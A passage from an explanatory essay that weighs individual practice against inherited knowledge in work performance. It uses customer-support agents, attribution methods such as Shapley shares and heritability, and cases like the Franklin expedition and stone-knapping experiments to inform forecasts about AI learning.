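# How Much of Human Work Performance Comes from Individual Practice and How Much from Inherited Knowledge

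## The question and the terms it needs

People do their jobs well partly because they have practised and partly because other people, past and present, worked out how to do those jobs and passed the know-how on. Several fields have studied the balance between the two. Researchers in cultural evolution look at what happens to people who lack a local group's know-how, psychologists study how skill grows with training, and labour economists study how wages and output rise with experience. Forecasters of artificial intelligence also want to know what a machine that learns quickly on the job would be worth, which seems to depend on how much of people's good performance comes from learning on the job.

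In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied customer-support agents at a firm that sells business software to small and medium-sized American companies. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat. A chat takes about 40 minutes on average, and agents spend much of that time finding out what is wrong. Whatever makes an agent useful in her first months reached her through one of four channels.

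### Four channels

A customer support agent learns partly through her own practice, meaning individual trial and error. She acts, sees the result and adjusts, without copying anyone or taking instruction. For example, a customer writes that he can't log in. She assumes he has forgotten his password, walks him through a reset, and discovers half an hour later that his caps lock was on. The next time someone can't log in, she asks about caps lock first.

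The people around her are the second channel. At the firm in the study, each agent has a weekly one-on-one meeting with her manager. The manager might explain what a tax change means for customers, or suggest how to handle one who is losing his temper. A colleague at the next desk may do the same informally.

The third is schooling and texts. She learned to read, write English and calculate percentages long before the firm hired her, and she can look things up in the firm's technical documentation.

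The fourth channel is the tools and procedures the firm gives her, such as the chat software and the rule that sends the next customer to whichever agent is free. The firm later added an AI assistant that shows her suggested replies and links to relevant documentation while she chats, which she may ignore. Service agents at Alibaba have a similar assistant, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), that helps them diagnose the customer's problem and draft a solution, mostly in the first stage of the chat. Tools differ from the other channels in that she can benefit from them without learning much. For example, she doesn't need to know why the routing rule works. The rule also stays in place if she resigns.

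Inherited knowledge is know-how that others worked out and passed on through people, schooling, texts, tools, procedures or organisations. "Inherited" here does not mean genetic. Inborn ability presumably affects how fast a worker learns, whether from practice or from others, but the split between practice and inherited knowledge leaves it out.

An observer usually can't tell from a performance whether it came from practice or inherited knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the best customer support agents often ask more questions before diagnosing a problem, which takes longer at first but makes them less likely to spend the chat on the wrong problem. A new agent could learn this habit from her own mistakes, or her manager could tell her about it in the first week. Her transcripts would show the same questions either way, which is a large part of why it is hard to estimate how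 much each source contributes.

### Terms for human learning

Social learning is learning by watching, copying, asking or having a teacher. The agent learns socially when she reads how a colleague calmed a customer and then tries the same phrases. Other animals also learn this way. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) lists songs, migration routes and foraging techniques among the traditions that whales and birds maintain by imitation. Inherited knowledge is what social learning delivers, though a tool can deliver it too. Cumulative culture is know-how that people have improved over generations until no single person could have invented it alone. The software that the agent supports is an example because it depends on bookkeeping conventions, programming languages and computer chips, each with a long history.

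Much know-how is hard to put into words. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and gave cycling and swimming as his first examples. A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and may even hold a wrong theory of how she does it. Polanyi argued that a skilled person relies on many small particulars, such as the movements of her muscles, while attending to the whole they add up to. If she turns her attention to the particulars, her performance suffers, as when a batsman looks at his bat instead of the ball and misses. Polanyi thought that recognition works the same way. People know a familiar face at a glance, although any description they could give would fit millions of others, and a medical student who has learned symptoms from a textbook still has to learn to recognize them in patients.

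Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. It differs from own practice, though the two are easy to confuse. Polanyi's students learn diagnosis by practising under a teacher's guidance, so part of their tacit knowledge comes from someone else. The support agent learned the lesson about caps lock entirely by herself, but it can be stated in one short sentence.

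Economists mostly use other terms, and these cut across the four channels. Learning by doing is their name for productivity that rises with experience of production. Jovanovic (1995) described it as an improvement in efficiency that occurs as a joint product with output: a firm builds aeroplanes or answers chats, and gets better at it as a side effect. The best-known treatment is a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow. According to Geanakoplos, in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*, Arrow surveyed the theories of learning and concluded that people learn from experience in solving new problems, and not from repetition. Yet he was also struck by a 1936 result of the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright, which seems to point the other way. Wright found that the labour hours needed for the Nth airframe followed the formula

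hours = b × N^(−1/3)

where b is the number of hours for the first one. On that formula the eighth airframe takes half the hours of the first, because the cube root of eight is two, and the sixty-fourth takes a quarter. A relation of this kind, between accumulated experience and performance or unit cost, is a learning curve.

The curve doesn't show who learned. The riveters may have become quicker with their hands, which would be own practice, or they may have picked up tricks from one another. The engineers may also have redesigned parts after workers told them which ones were awkward to fit. So learning by doing, despite its name, often mixes own practice with social learning.

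Informal learning is broader still. In *The importance of informal learning at work* (IZA World of Labor), the economist Andries de Grip proposes a definition that includes learning by doing, watching other workers, instructions, feedback from supervisors or co-workers, and self-study. He also quotes a definition from education research that excludes learning by doing. A large percentage for "informal learning" or "workplace learning" therefore can't be treated as a figure for practice without checking which definition it is based on.

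Human capital is the productive skill and knowledge that a worker carries, and economists usually infer it from wages. Jacob Mincer's earnings function, from the 1960s, relates a worker's wage to her education and work experience. This resembles the split between inheritance and practice but differs from it because her years of experience include everything that colleagues and managers taught her in that time. Coworker learning is the gaining of skill from colleagues in the same workplace. Organisational knowledge is the know-how in a firm's routines, equipment and division of labour. It stays behind when a worker leaves, so it isn't part of her human capital, even if it raised her output (and perhaps her pay) while she was there.

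### Two hard cases

Suppose the agent's manager cuts the endings off twenty old chats and has her diagnose each problem before he shows her the actual fault. This looks like her own practice, since she is acting, seeing results and adjusting. But her manager picked the chats and supplied the answers, and knowing which exercises to set is itself know-how.

Polanyi argued that instructions always leave a gap that the pupil has to bridge by an intelligent effort, and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell her. This is a reason not to credit the teacher with all of the pupil's skill. It is reasonable to count her attempts and corrections as her own practice, and the design of the exercise and the answers as inherited knowledge. But she would have lacked the skill without either, so dividing the credit between them requires a separate rule.

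The other case is very new knowledge. A software update breaks the payroll screen. A colleague spends a day trying things until one works, and a week later he tells the agent, who then fixes her next customer's problem in two minutes. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the solution to a new bug as an example of what a manager might share in the weekly session.) Although the fix is only a week old, it is inherited knowledge for her because somebody told her about it, while for the colleague who found it, it is own practice. The terms describe how a particular person acquired a piece of know-how, and two people can learn the same thing in different ways.

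The answer changes if one asks about the team instead of the agent, because the team found the fix itself by trial and error. Over a large enough group and a long enough period, much inherited knowledge began as somebody's practice. Finding that an agent inherited a hypothetical 80% of her performance would therefore show that other people did most of the trial and error behind it, not that trial and error matters little to the economy. The natural unit is the individual worker, and anyone who gives an estimate for a team, a firm or a country should say so.

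The AI assistant is a more unusual example of the same case. Its developer trained it on past conversations between customers and agents, and flagged the ones handled by top performers. A suggestion on the new agent's screen may contain something a better agent learned by practice, even if the two have never spoken. For the new agent, it counts as inherited knowledge that came through a tool.

### Terms for machine learning, and why forecasters ask

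The assistant builds on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Pretraining is the first training stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human-made text, including Wikipedia, digitised books and large parts of the internet. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network influences another. The model learns more than facts. If someone asks for an email that refuses an employee a raise, the model will probably write it in a professional and conciliatory tone, although no programmer specified what such a tone is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a sign that models can acquire tacit knowledge from the examples in their training data. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that cultural evolution produced these data. In the terms above, pretraining supplies a model with a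 large stock of inherited knowledge.

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it according to how well they score. For example, a program might play a game against copies of itself and shift towards the moves that won. The system generates its own data by acting, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues use an example from physics to explain why this could matter. An algorithm trained on all human knowledge from before the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum physics, could not have predicted the outcome, so somebody had to run the experiment. Reinforcement learning is thus closer to a person's own practice, but people still choose the tasks, as a teacher does when setting an exercise, and often supply the scores. Developers commonly have human evaluators rank a model's answers, then train the model towards the kind of answer that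 ranks well.

In-context learning is a model's adaptation to material in its current input, with its weights unchanged. *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling* (2023), one of many papers on the subject, describes a model that picks up new patterns from earlier text in its context and applies them to new tasks. For example, a model can answer questions about a product released yesterday if the user pastes in the manual, but not in a new conversation without it. This resembles a person gaining inherited knowledge by reading. In-context learning can also work like practice, as when a model tries something else after its own failed attempt returns an error message.

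Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without loss of earlier skills. People do this all the time. *Learning to learn without forgetting using attention* (Vettoruzzo, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2025) notes that machine-learning methods tend to overwrite what they learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article published by Transformer in early 2026, reported that developers at the time usually froze a leading model's weights on release, and that a chatbot that seemed to remember its user was retrieving notes from a separate database.

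Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or attempt. A support agent who learns to recognise a new bug after two chats is more sample-efficient than one who needs twenty.

Forecasters ask how much of human performance comes from practice and how much from inherited knowledge because the answer seems to affect what a faster-learning AI would add. Language models already get much inherited knowledge from pretraining, while reinforcement learning and continual learning correspond more closely to practice. If the support agent owes most of her performance to practice, a system that had much better sample efficiency and kept learning after release might supply most of what a model with frozen weights lacks, and the effect on work could be great. Faster practice would add less if she relies mostly on inherited knowledge, because the model may already have most of what she uses.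 Forecasters dispute whether this simple argument holds.

### From one worker to a forecast

"Share of performance" has more than one reasonable meaning, so the first step in estimating it is to decide what the percentage measures. The most direct way to learn what inherited knowledge contributes is to study people who had to do without it, such as explorers in places where local foragers lived well, and to compare humans with other apes. Laboratory experiments provide a more controlled comparison by giving the same task to lone learners and to chains of learners who pass on what they find.

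Evidence from actual jobs starts with how much workers improve as they gain experience. That total overstates the contribution of individual practice because it includes what workers learned from colleagues. Isolating practice means subtracting that learning, then separating the worker's contribution from that of the firm, the tools and the country she works in. Once we have a figure for people, we can make the same division for AI systems, which also inherit some things and learn others by trial and error. It makes sense to examine what forecasters infer from the split, and to calculate the effect of faster learning on economic output, only after that.

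## Deciding what the percentage measures

The question "What percentage of a worker's performance comes from practice?" has no answer until the person asking it chooses what to imagine removed, which scale to measure performance on, and whether the percentage concerns a worker's level of performance or the differences between workers. Two people who choose differently can agree on every fact about a job and still give very different percentages.

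Practice and inherited knowledge are hard to measure separately because they work together. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first printed in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) compared a similar problem, separating the effects of genes and environment, to measuring what two men contribute to building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact, nobody can say how much of a single result each one produced. The customer support agent's case is similar, because her practice at diagnosing faults would be worth little if she had no idea what payroll software was for.

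We can still ask what the builders would have managed without one of the two sources, practice or inherited knowledge. The invented numbers below show how the number of problems an agent solves in a week might depend on both.

| What the agent has | Problems solved per week |
|---|---|
| Neither source | 2 |
| Practice only | 3 |
| Inherited knowledge only | 20 |
| Both | 60 |

Practice adds one problem a week if she has no inherited knowledge and forty if she has it.

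### Taking one source away

The removal share is the fraction of performance lost when one source goes and the other stays.

- Without inherited knowledge, she falls from 60 to 3, and (60 − 3) / 60 = 95%.
- Without practice, she falls from 60 to 20, and (60 − 20) / 60 = 67%.

These removal shares sum to 162% because they count some problems twice. Compared with having neither source, she solves 1 more problem with practice alone, 18 more with inherited knowledge alone, and 58 more with both. The remaining 39 of those 58 require both sources, so she loses them if either is removed, and each share includes them.

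Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how much of a disease each risk factor causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) cites a large international study that attributed 39.1% of oesophageal cancer deaths to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass index and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. These shares add up to 115.8%, even before any other cause is counted. Lee and Wu prefer to give the combination of risk factors its own share. Among Taiwanese men, they attribute 18.5% of oral cancer deaths to chewing betel quid alone, 19.7% to smoking alone and 27.1% to the two together. Ending betel chewing would then prevent 45.6% of the deaths, because it would also prevent the 27.1% attributed to the combination.

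A removal share also depends on exactly what is removed. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that a broad enough definition of a cause can push its share up to 100%. For example, one could attribute every case of breast cancer to being over 15 years old. The share for inherited knowledge likewise depends on how broadly we define it. If the agent loses only what the firm's training course taught her, she may recover within months, but if she loses the ability to read, she can't answer any chats, and the share reaches 100% however much she has practised.

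Levine argues that such a figure means little unless someone can name an intervention that would cause the removal. Eliminating obesity through better diets, for example, would affect deaths differently from eliminating it through liposuction. Removing practice from a support centre is fairly easy to picture, because the firm could replace every agent each Monday with someone who has just finished training. Removing inherited knowledge is harder to picture. If only one agent forgot everything, that agent could ask a colleague, but if everyone forgot, there would be nobody to ask and no software to support.

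The removal share of practice is the relevant one for a forecaster asking what an AI system lacks when it has people's inherited knowledge but can't learn on the job. In the example, such a system solves 20 problems a week, and giving it an agent's practice would triple that. The 67% covers only the step from no practice to the usual amount, so ten times as much practice wouldn't necessarily add ten times as much. The removal share of inherited knowledge suits questions about starting from scratch, such as how a group of people would manage if cut off from everyone else's know-how.

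### Making the shares sum to 100%

Another approach is to start with an agent that has neither practice nor inherited knowledge and add them one at a time. The result depends heavily on which is added first.

| Order | Inherited knowledge adds | Practice adds |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited knowledge first | 20 − 2 = 18 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Practice first | 60 − 3 = 57 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Average | 37.5 | 20.5 |

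Either order accounts for the whole gain of 58, but practice's share is 40/58, or 69%, if it comes last and 1/58, or 2%, if it comes first.

The Shapley share is a source's average contribution over every possible order of adding the sources. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 as a way to divide winnings among cooperating players. Here inherited knowledge gets 37.5/58, or about 65%, and practice gets 20.5/58, or about 35%.

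Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend this method to economists whose results depend on several interacting causes. They describe it as the only method that meets four conditions: the contributions sum to the total, the order in which causes are considered makes no difference, a cause that never changes the result is credited with nothing, and contributions scale with the result. Their worked example shows that the method splits a two-way interaction equally between the two causes. Each source is therefore credited with 19.5 of the agent's 39 joint problems, on top of the 18 that inherited knowledge adds alone and the 1 that practice adds alone.

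The equal split is a convention, and no fact about the agent makes it correct. Levine, following the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, considers it meaningless to divide up causes that act together. Shapley shares don't answer that objection or Lewontin's, but they divide credit consistently, which is useful to someone who needs a single pair of numbers and has no reason to prefer one order over the other.

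The averaged percentages are much less useful for predicting what happens if something changes. Neither losing practice nor gaining it would change the agent's output by 35%. A forecaster also often has a reason to prefer one order. Language models get most of their inherited knowledge first, in pretraining, so the question is usually how much practice adds after that. In that case, the 40 problems that practice adds are a better measure than the average of that figure and the 1 problem it adds for someone who knows nothing. Reporting an interaction this large separately, as Lee and Wu do, also seems more informative. Inherited knowledge alone would then account for 31% of the gain of 58, practice alone for 2%, and their interaction for 67%.

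### Choosing a scale

The calculations so far count problems solved, so going from 20 to 60 counts for more than going from 2 to 20. One might object that tripling is a smaller improvement than a tenfold increase. Logarithms treat it that way, because they turn equal ratios into equal steps: 2 to 20 counts the same as 20 to 200. With natural logarithms (written ln), the calculation becomes:

| Order | Inherited knowledge adds | Practice adds |
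|---|---|---|
| Inherited knowledge first | ln(20/2) = 2.303 | ln(60/20) = 1.099 |
| Practice first | ln(60/3) = 2.996 | ln(3/2) = 0.405 |
| Average | 2.649 | 0.752 |

The total is ln(60/2) = 3.401. Inherited knowledge now gets 2.649/3.401, or about 78%, and practice 0.752/3.401, or about 22%.

Output units suit forecasts of totals, such as how many agents a firm will need or how much revenue they will bring in, where each extra problem solved is worth about the same. Logarithms are better for growth rates and multipliers, or for comparing jobs whose outputs have nothing in common. Economists usually analyse the logarithm of wages, so shares from wage studies tend to be based on logarithms.

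Removal shares can make large differences look small. Losses of 95% and 67% look fairly similar, but the first cuts an agent's output to a twentieth and the second to a third. Similarly, suppose an agent resolves 90% of her chats with inherited knowledge alone and 98% once she has practice. Without practice, she loses only about 8% of her successes but has five times as many failures. Which matters more depends on how serious a failure is.

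Whether the two sources reinforce each other also depends on the scale. Suppose the agent with both had solved 30 problems instead of 60. Practice would then raise output by half with or without inherited knowledge, so there would be no interaction on the logarithmic scale. There would still be an interaction in output units, because practice would add 10 problems with inherited knowledge and 1 without it. Lee and Wu likewise find that their interaction share is zero only when the effects of two causes are additive.

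Another drawback of logarithms is that they are sensitive to the starting point. Audoly and colleagues stress that a Shapley calculation divides only the gain over a baseline, which here is the 2 problems a week that the agent solves with neither source. That number is the hardest of the four to observe, since every adult has both practised and learned from others. If it were 0.5 instead of 2, the share of practice would rise only from 35% to 36% in output units, but from 22% to 30% in logarithms. A baseline of zero would make the logarithmic share impossible to calculate.

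### Levels and differences between workers

Researchers seldom have all four numbers. They usually have data on many workers who differ in experience, schooling and pay. They can use these data to estimate a different kind of percentage, the share of the variation between workers that is associated with each cause.

Genetics has a long history of confusion over this. Heritability is the fraction of the differences in a trait, within some population, that genetic differences cause. Block (1996), in *How Heritability Misleads about Race*, points out that genes determine how many fingers people have, yet the heritability of finger number is probably very low, because most of the variation comes from accidents and problems before birth. Earrings were once the reverse. When only women wore them, having an earring was highly heritable, since it went with a chromosomal difference, although no gene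 codes for earrings. Block also quotes Charles Murray, a co-author of *The Bell Curve*, as telling an interviewer that a heritability of 60% meant "60 percent of the IQ in any given person". (Murray complained that he had been quoted out of context, and Block accepts that the book itself doesn't make this mistake.)

Like the genes for five fingers, knowledge that everyone shares can be essential without explaining any of the differences between people. Suppose that everyone in a country has the inherited knowledge in the invented example, but only half of the workers have practised. Those who have practised solve 60 problems a week, and the rest solve 20. Practice accounts for 100% of the difference between the two groups and inherited knowledge for 0%, although the experienced workers would solve only 3 problems a week without inherited knowledge.

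We can now add a second country of the same size, where nobody has the inherited knowledge. The half of its workers who have practised solve 3 problems each, and the other half solve 2. Variance, the usual measure of variation, is the average squared distance from the mean. Across both countries, the mean is 21.25 and the variance is about 552.

- The country averages are 40 and 2.5, each 18.75 from the mean. Squaring that gives about 352, so inherited knowledge accounts for 64% of the variance.
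- Workers who have practised average 31.5 and the others 11, each 10.25 from the mean. Squaring that gives about 105, so practice accounts for 19%.
- The interaction accounts for the remaining 95, or 17%.

The share attributed to inherited knowledge has risen from zero to nearly two thirds, although what each worker can do hasn't changed. Lewontin warned that a division of variance holds only for the population it was calculated from, at that time. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of his article, asks which mix of genes and environments should count as standard, and there is no obvious answer. The choice of two equal countries where half the workers are novices is certainly arbitrary.

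He also warned that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. That would happen here if every worker practised. Workers would solve 60 problems in one country and 3 in the other, and the variance would rise from 552 to 812.

Real data show similar shifts. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, discuss a study of twins' reading and spelling scores. Heritability in kindergarten was 0.84 in Australia but 0.33 in Sweden and Norway, where it rose to 0.79 a year later. Australian children had compulsory reading lessons in kindergarten, while Scandinavian children started them in first grade, and until then some learned much more at home than others. Once the children all had similar lessons, most of the remaining differences were genetic, though lessons still mattered to reading. *Worldwide Well-Being*, a study based on simulated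 twins, found that genes accounted for a somewhat smaller share of the differences in well-being worldwide than within single nations, because differences between countries added to the total variation.

The share also depends on which causes the researcher includes. Parents pass on culture as well as genes, and if a model leaves out culture, its estimate of genetic influence can include cultural effects. According to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, estimates of the heritability of IQ fall from 0.5–0.8 to 0.29–0.42 when the model includes cultural transmission from parents. Similarly, the effect attributed to years of experience in a wage study includes the effect of coaching from colleagues.

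A share of the differences in performance is useful to an employer choosing among applicants from the same country, but it is a poor guide to what an AI system needs, because the system may lack something that every applicant has. Even careful studies of workers in one country, including the published estimates of how much people learn from coworkers, can't measure the value of literacy or arithmetic if all the workers can read and count.

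### Inherited knowledge began as somebody's practice

Even if a forecaster settles all of this and concludes that the agent owes 65% of her performance to inherited knowledge, someone could reply that this knowledge, like the fix for the payroll screen, was once somebody's practice. Uchiyama and colleagues describe the human environment as full of solutions that people discovered and refined over history by luck, trial and error or recombining older ideas. On that view, practice may deserve most of the credit. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes traces knowledge back in the same way when he argues that machines able to learn as people do could work out new know-how for themselves.

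A simple calculation shows how far the reply can go. Assume that the agent owes 35% of her know-how to her own practice and 65% to her teachers, that her teachers owed theirs to practice and teaching in the same proportions, and so on. Going back five generations, the part that nobody in the chain worked out by practice is 0.65^5, or about 12%. After ten generations it is about 1%. Almost all of the know-how now counts as somebody's practice, though the agent's own share is still 35%. (The calculation leaves out luck, and it assumes that credit passes neatly from one generation to the next.)

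How much an agent learns from practice also depends on inherited knowledge, which is why practice adds 40 problems a week for an agent who has that knowledge and only 1 for an agent who doesn't. The agent who learned to ask about caps lock already knew what a password was and that capital letters matter in one. Otherwise, she would have had far too many possible causes to try. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, suggests that teaching helps people make the most of a short life by giving them the best data to learn from.

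These arguments are compatible if we separate practice's share in one worker's lifetime from its share in the whole history of a technique. Griffiths notes that even a person who spends her whole life learning has well under a million hours of experience to learn from. A technique that took people many millions of hours to work out must therefore reach any one worker mostly as inherited knowledge, even if people first found every step by trial.

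The lifetime share is the relevant measure of how well an AI system could do an existing job, since the system can start with much of what earlier people found. The historical share bears on whether AI could advance a field beyond what people already know, where there is nobody to copy. The distinction between the two shares is less clear for machines because, as Griffiths points out, developers can copy what one system has learned directly into another.

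### A checklist for published shares

- Does the percentage concern the level of performance or the differences between people? If it concerns differences, find out which people, and list what all of them already know.
- Is it a share of one worker's performance, of a team's, or of the history of a technique?
- What exactly does the author take away, and could anything in the real world take it away? Check whether "inherited knowledge" includes language and tools, and whether "experience" includes help from colleagues.
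- Does the other source stay in place? A removal share for practice means something different for an agent who can read the manual than for one who can't.
- Would the shares of all the sources sum to 100%? If they would, find out who gets the credit for the interaction. If they sum to more, don't subtract one from 100% to get the other.
- Is the scale in output units, logarithms, wages or success rates, and what is the baseline?

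## Removing inherited knowledge: explorers, foragers and apes

Nobody can make an adult forget everything she learned from other people, so evidence about life without inherited knowledge has to come from people who only partly lack it. Some explorers ended up in places where they lacked the local know-how. Some groups lost techniques that their grandparents had used, and small children haven't had time to learn much from anyone. The people in these cases usually lacked something else besides the knowledge.

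Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that people have succeeded in so many habitats because they can learn from others, and that no individual is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one of them. As an illustration, they ask the reader to imagine being marooned in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic.

### Stranded explorers

The Inuit of that region wore parkas of caribou skin taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They lived in snow houses with long, low entrance tunnels that kept the heat in, and burned seal fat in lamps carved from soapstone. To catch a seal, a hunter found a breathing hole in the ice, smelled it to check that it was still in use, and hung a bit of down over the opening. He then stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

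Sir John Franklin's British expedition spent the winter of 1846 at King William Island after ice trapped its two ships. The expedition had a large library, a hand-picked crew and food for three years. When the food ran short, the men set off on foot, and all of them died of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". Boyd and colleagues conclude that the sailors, who were as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to learn, starved because they lacked local knowledge. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

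Several other factors complicate the comparison. Boyd and colleagues mention that lead from the tinned food may have weakened Franklin's men, and men with scurvy would have been too ill to take up seal hunting. The expedition was also large. Holmes (2016) counts 128 officers and crew besides Franklin in *The Secret of Our Success*, a magazine article with the same title as the 2015 book in which Henrich developed the argument. The local Inuit lived in small groups, and Amundsen had a crew of six. It is doubtful that the island could have fed 129 extra people even if all of them had been experts. Franklin's men also had less practice than "two years" suggests, since they could eat the ship's stores for most of that time and presumably had little reason to hunt until they were already weak. In their favour, Holmes points out that they were mostly young and healthy and had no children or old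 people to support.

Boyd and colleagues say that the "lost European explorer experiment" has happened many times, and also cite the Burke and Wills expedition into the Australian outback. But these cases are not a random sample, because explorers who starve become famous. A different list could include Alexander Selkirk, who lived alone for more than four years on an island off Chile, though he had a musket and could hunt goats that earlier sailors had left there. A fair test would need a record of all strandings, and I know of no reason to think the famous ones are typical.

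If we accept the Franklin case anyway, the removal share of local knowledge is 100%, because people survive with it and die without it. The
figure is this high largely because survival is all or nothing. An expedition that finds 80% of the food it needs eventually starves, just like one that finds none, so we can't tell from the deaths how much of the job the men had learned. The removal share of practice might also be close to 100%, since a Netsilik man who had heard every detail of seal hunting but had never held a harpoon would probably have gone hungry too.

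The sailors also lacked only a small part of inherited knowledge. They could still read, sew, navigate and shoot. The case therefore shows how much one region's know-how mattered to people who already had a lot of other know-how, most of it suited to other places.

### Groups that lost techniques

The case of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland is closer to a true removal of inherited knowledge, because the people and the place stayed the same. According to Boyd and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older, knowledgeable members of the group, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. The group couldn't hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the char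 in the local streams. Around 1862, Inuit migrants from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once.

The survivors remembered that such things existed, so they knew what to aim for, and they had about forty years to experiment. Making a good bow was still hard, because they had only driftwood, horn and antler, and Inuit bows relied on several features working together, including a recurved shape and a web of sinew lashed to the back. Boyd and colleagues explain that a small random change to a fairly good bow improves it about half the time, whereas a large change rarely does. A hunter who inherits a decent bow can therefore improve it by tinkering, but one who starts with a stick has to make large changes, most of which fail.

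Disease is again a confound. The population shrank after the epidemic and grew after the migrants came, as we would expect if the tools mattered, but the epidemic also left fewer hunters, and the migrants brought other things besides kayaks. The group's quick adoption of the tools is better evidence that they mattered, because people seldom take up useless tools. Still, the group survived for forty years without these techniques. Losing part of its inherited knowledge left it with less food and perhaps caused some deaths, but nobody measured these losses, so we can't calculate a percentage.

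The Tasmanian case is older and harder to interpret. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, and Holmes reports that over time the islanders lost bone tools, stone spear points, fishing and fitted clothing. Henrich argues that the population's small size and isolation caused these losses, because with fewer skilled people to copy, mistakes in copying accumulate faster than improvements. But people may also abandon a tool because the climate or the available food has changed and it is no longer worth making. The Polar Inuit's behaviour showed that they still wanted kayaks, but there is no similar evidence that Tasmanians still wanted most of what they stopped using.

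### Recipes that their users can't explain

Manioc, a staple root for many people in the Amazon, contains compounds that release cyanide. Holmes describes how cooks scrape, grate, soak and boil it, then leave it to stand for two days. Few of them have ever seen cyanide poisoning, because nobody skips the steps. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating the reef fish most likely to carry a dangerous toxin. Boyd and colleagues report that the women agree on the taboos but give quite different reasons for them.

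It's hard to see how a cook could find such a recipe through her own practice, because practice requires her to notice the result of what she does. *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* (Sterelny, 2023) discusses the similar case of Central American communities that add ash to maize meal. The ash releases niacin, which prevents pellagra, a chronic disease. Someone who leaves out the ash one evening will feel no worse the next morning, and if she falls ill months later, she has no particular reason to blame the maize.

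Generalising from these examples also requires care, because researchers notice a puzzling custom when it turns out to do some good. Boyd and colleagues themselves say that people who copy what they don't understand will also pick up useless and harmful practices. And whoever introduced a step may have been able to explain it, even though today's cooks can't.

Sterelny accepts the examples but thinks they make foragers' knowledge look too much like a set of recipes. A recipe works for anyone who follows the steps, while a skill lets a person handle unfamiliar cases. For example, a tracker has to recognise prints that are old, incomplete or overlapping, and no list of steps covers every case. Arrow-making also takes skill because no two pieces of wood are quite alike. Skills take long practice, so a person's own share of the credit should be greater for tracking than for cooking manioc, even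 if she couldn't have learned either without help.

He also disagrees about why the explorers failed. He argues that an observant person could discover almost any single fact that foragers know about plants or animals, but that there are far too many to discover in one lifetime. Forager communities often recognise hundreds of plant species, and sometimes thousands. If he is right, inherited knowledge mostly saves people time, and its removal share depends heavily on how long a person has to catch up without it.

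### What people can work out alone

Boyd and colleagues were partly arguing against the psychologist Steven Pinker and others, who hold that humans occupy a "cognitive niche". On this view, people reason about cause and effect to invent tools, traps and weapons suited to wherever they live, and they test and refine these within a lifetime. Others then learn from the inventors, so the effort that went into an invention benefits everyone who uses it. Both sides agree that people copy, but they disagree about whether those who copy an invention, or at least those who invent it, usually understand why it works.

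The history of the kayak keel partly supports both sides. When firearms reached West Greenland, hunters found that a kayak veered off course before they could pick up a gun and aim. In 1824, a prominent hunter called Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't help, and then fastened a wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied it. Embarrassed by their crude versions, they hid them below the waterline. The plates worked there, and hunters spent the next fifty years improving them. Reimer reasoned and tested, as Pinker would expect, but the decisive step of mounting the plate underwater was an accident, and no single hunter developed the keel alone.

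*Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* describes an old complaint that researchers take it for granted that human skills come from other people but demand proof of such culture in apes. In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) tested the assumption about humans by studying knapping, the making of sharp stone tools by striking one stone against another. The oldest knapping industry, the Oldowan, is about 2.6 million years old, and many archaeologists had argued that its makers must have copied the techniques from each other.

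Snyder and colleagues left 28 people alone, one at a time, for up to four hours with a granite block, a river cobble, a painted glass hemisphere and a box that contained a reward and was tied shut with rope. Nobody mentioned stone tools to them. In a questionnaire afterwards, 25 of them reported that they had never knapped or seen anyone do it. All 25 used at least one knapping technique, and 22 of them made cutting tools and used them without any further hint. Two participants who had never heard of stone tools each made their first cutting tool in under 25 minutes. Together, the participants used all four early techniques the researchers were looking for.

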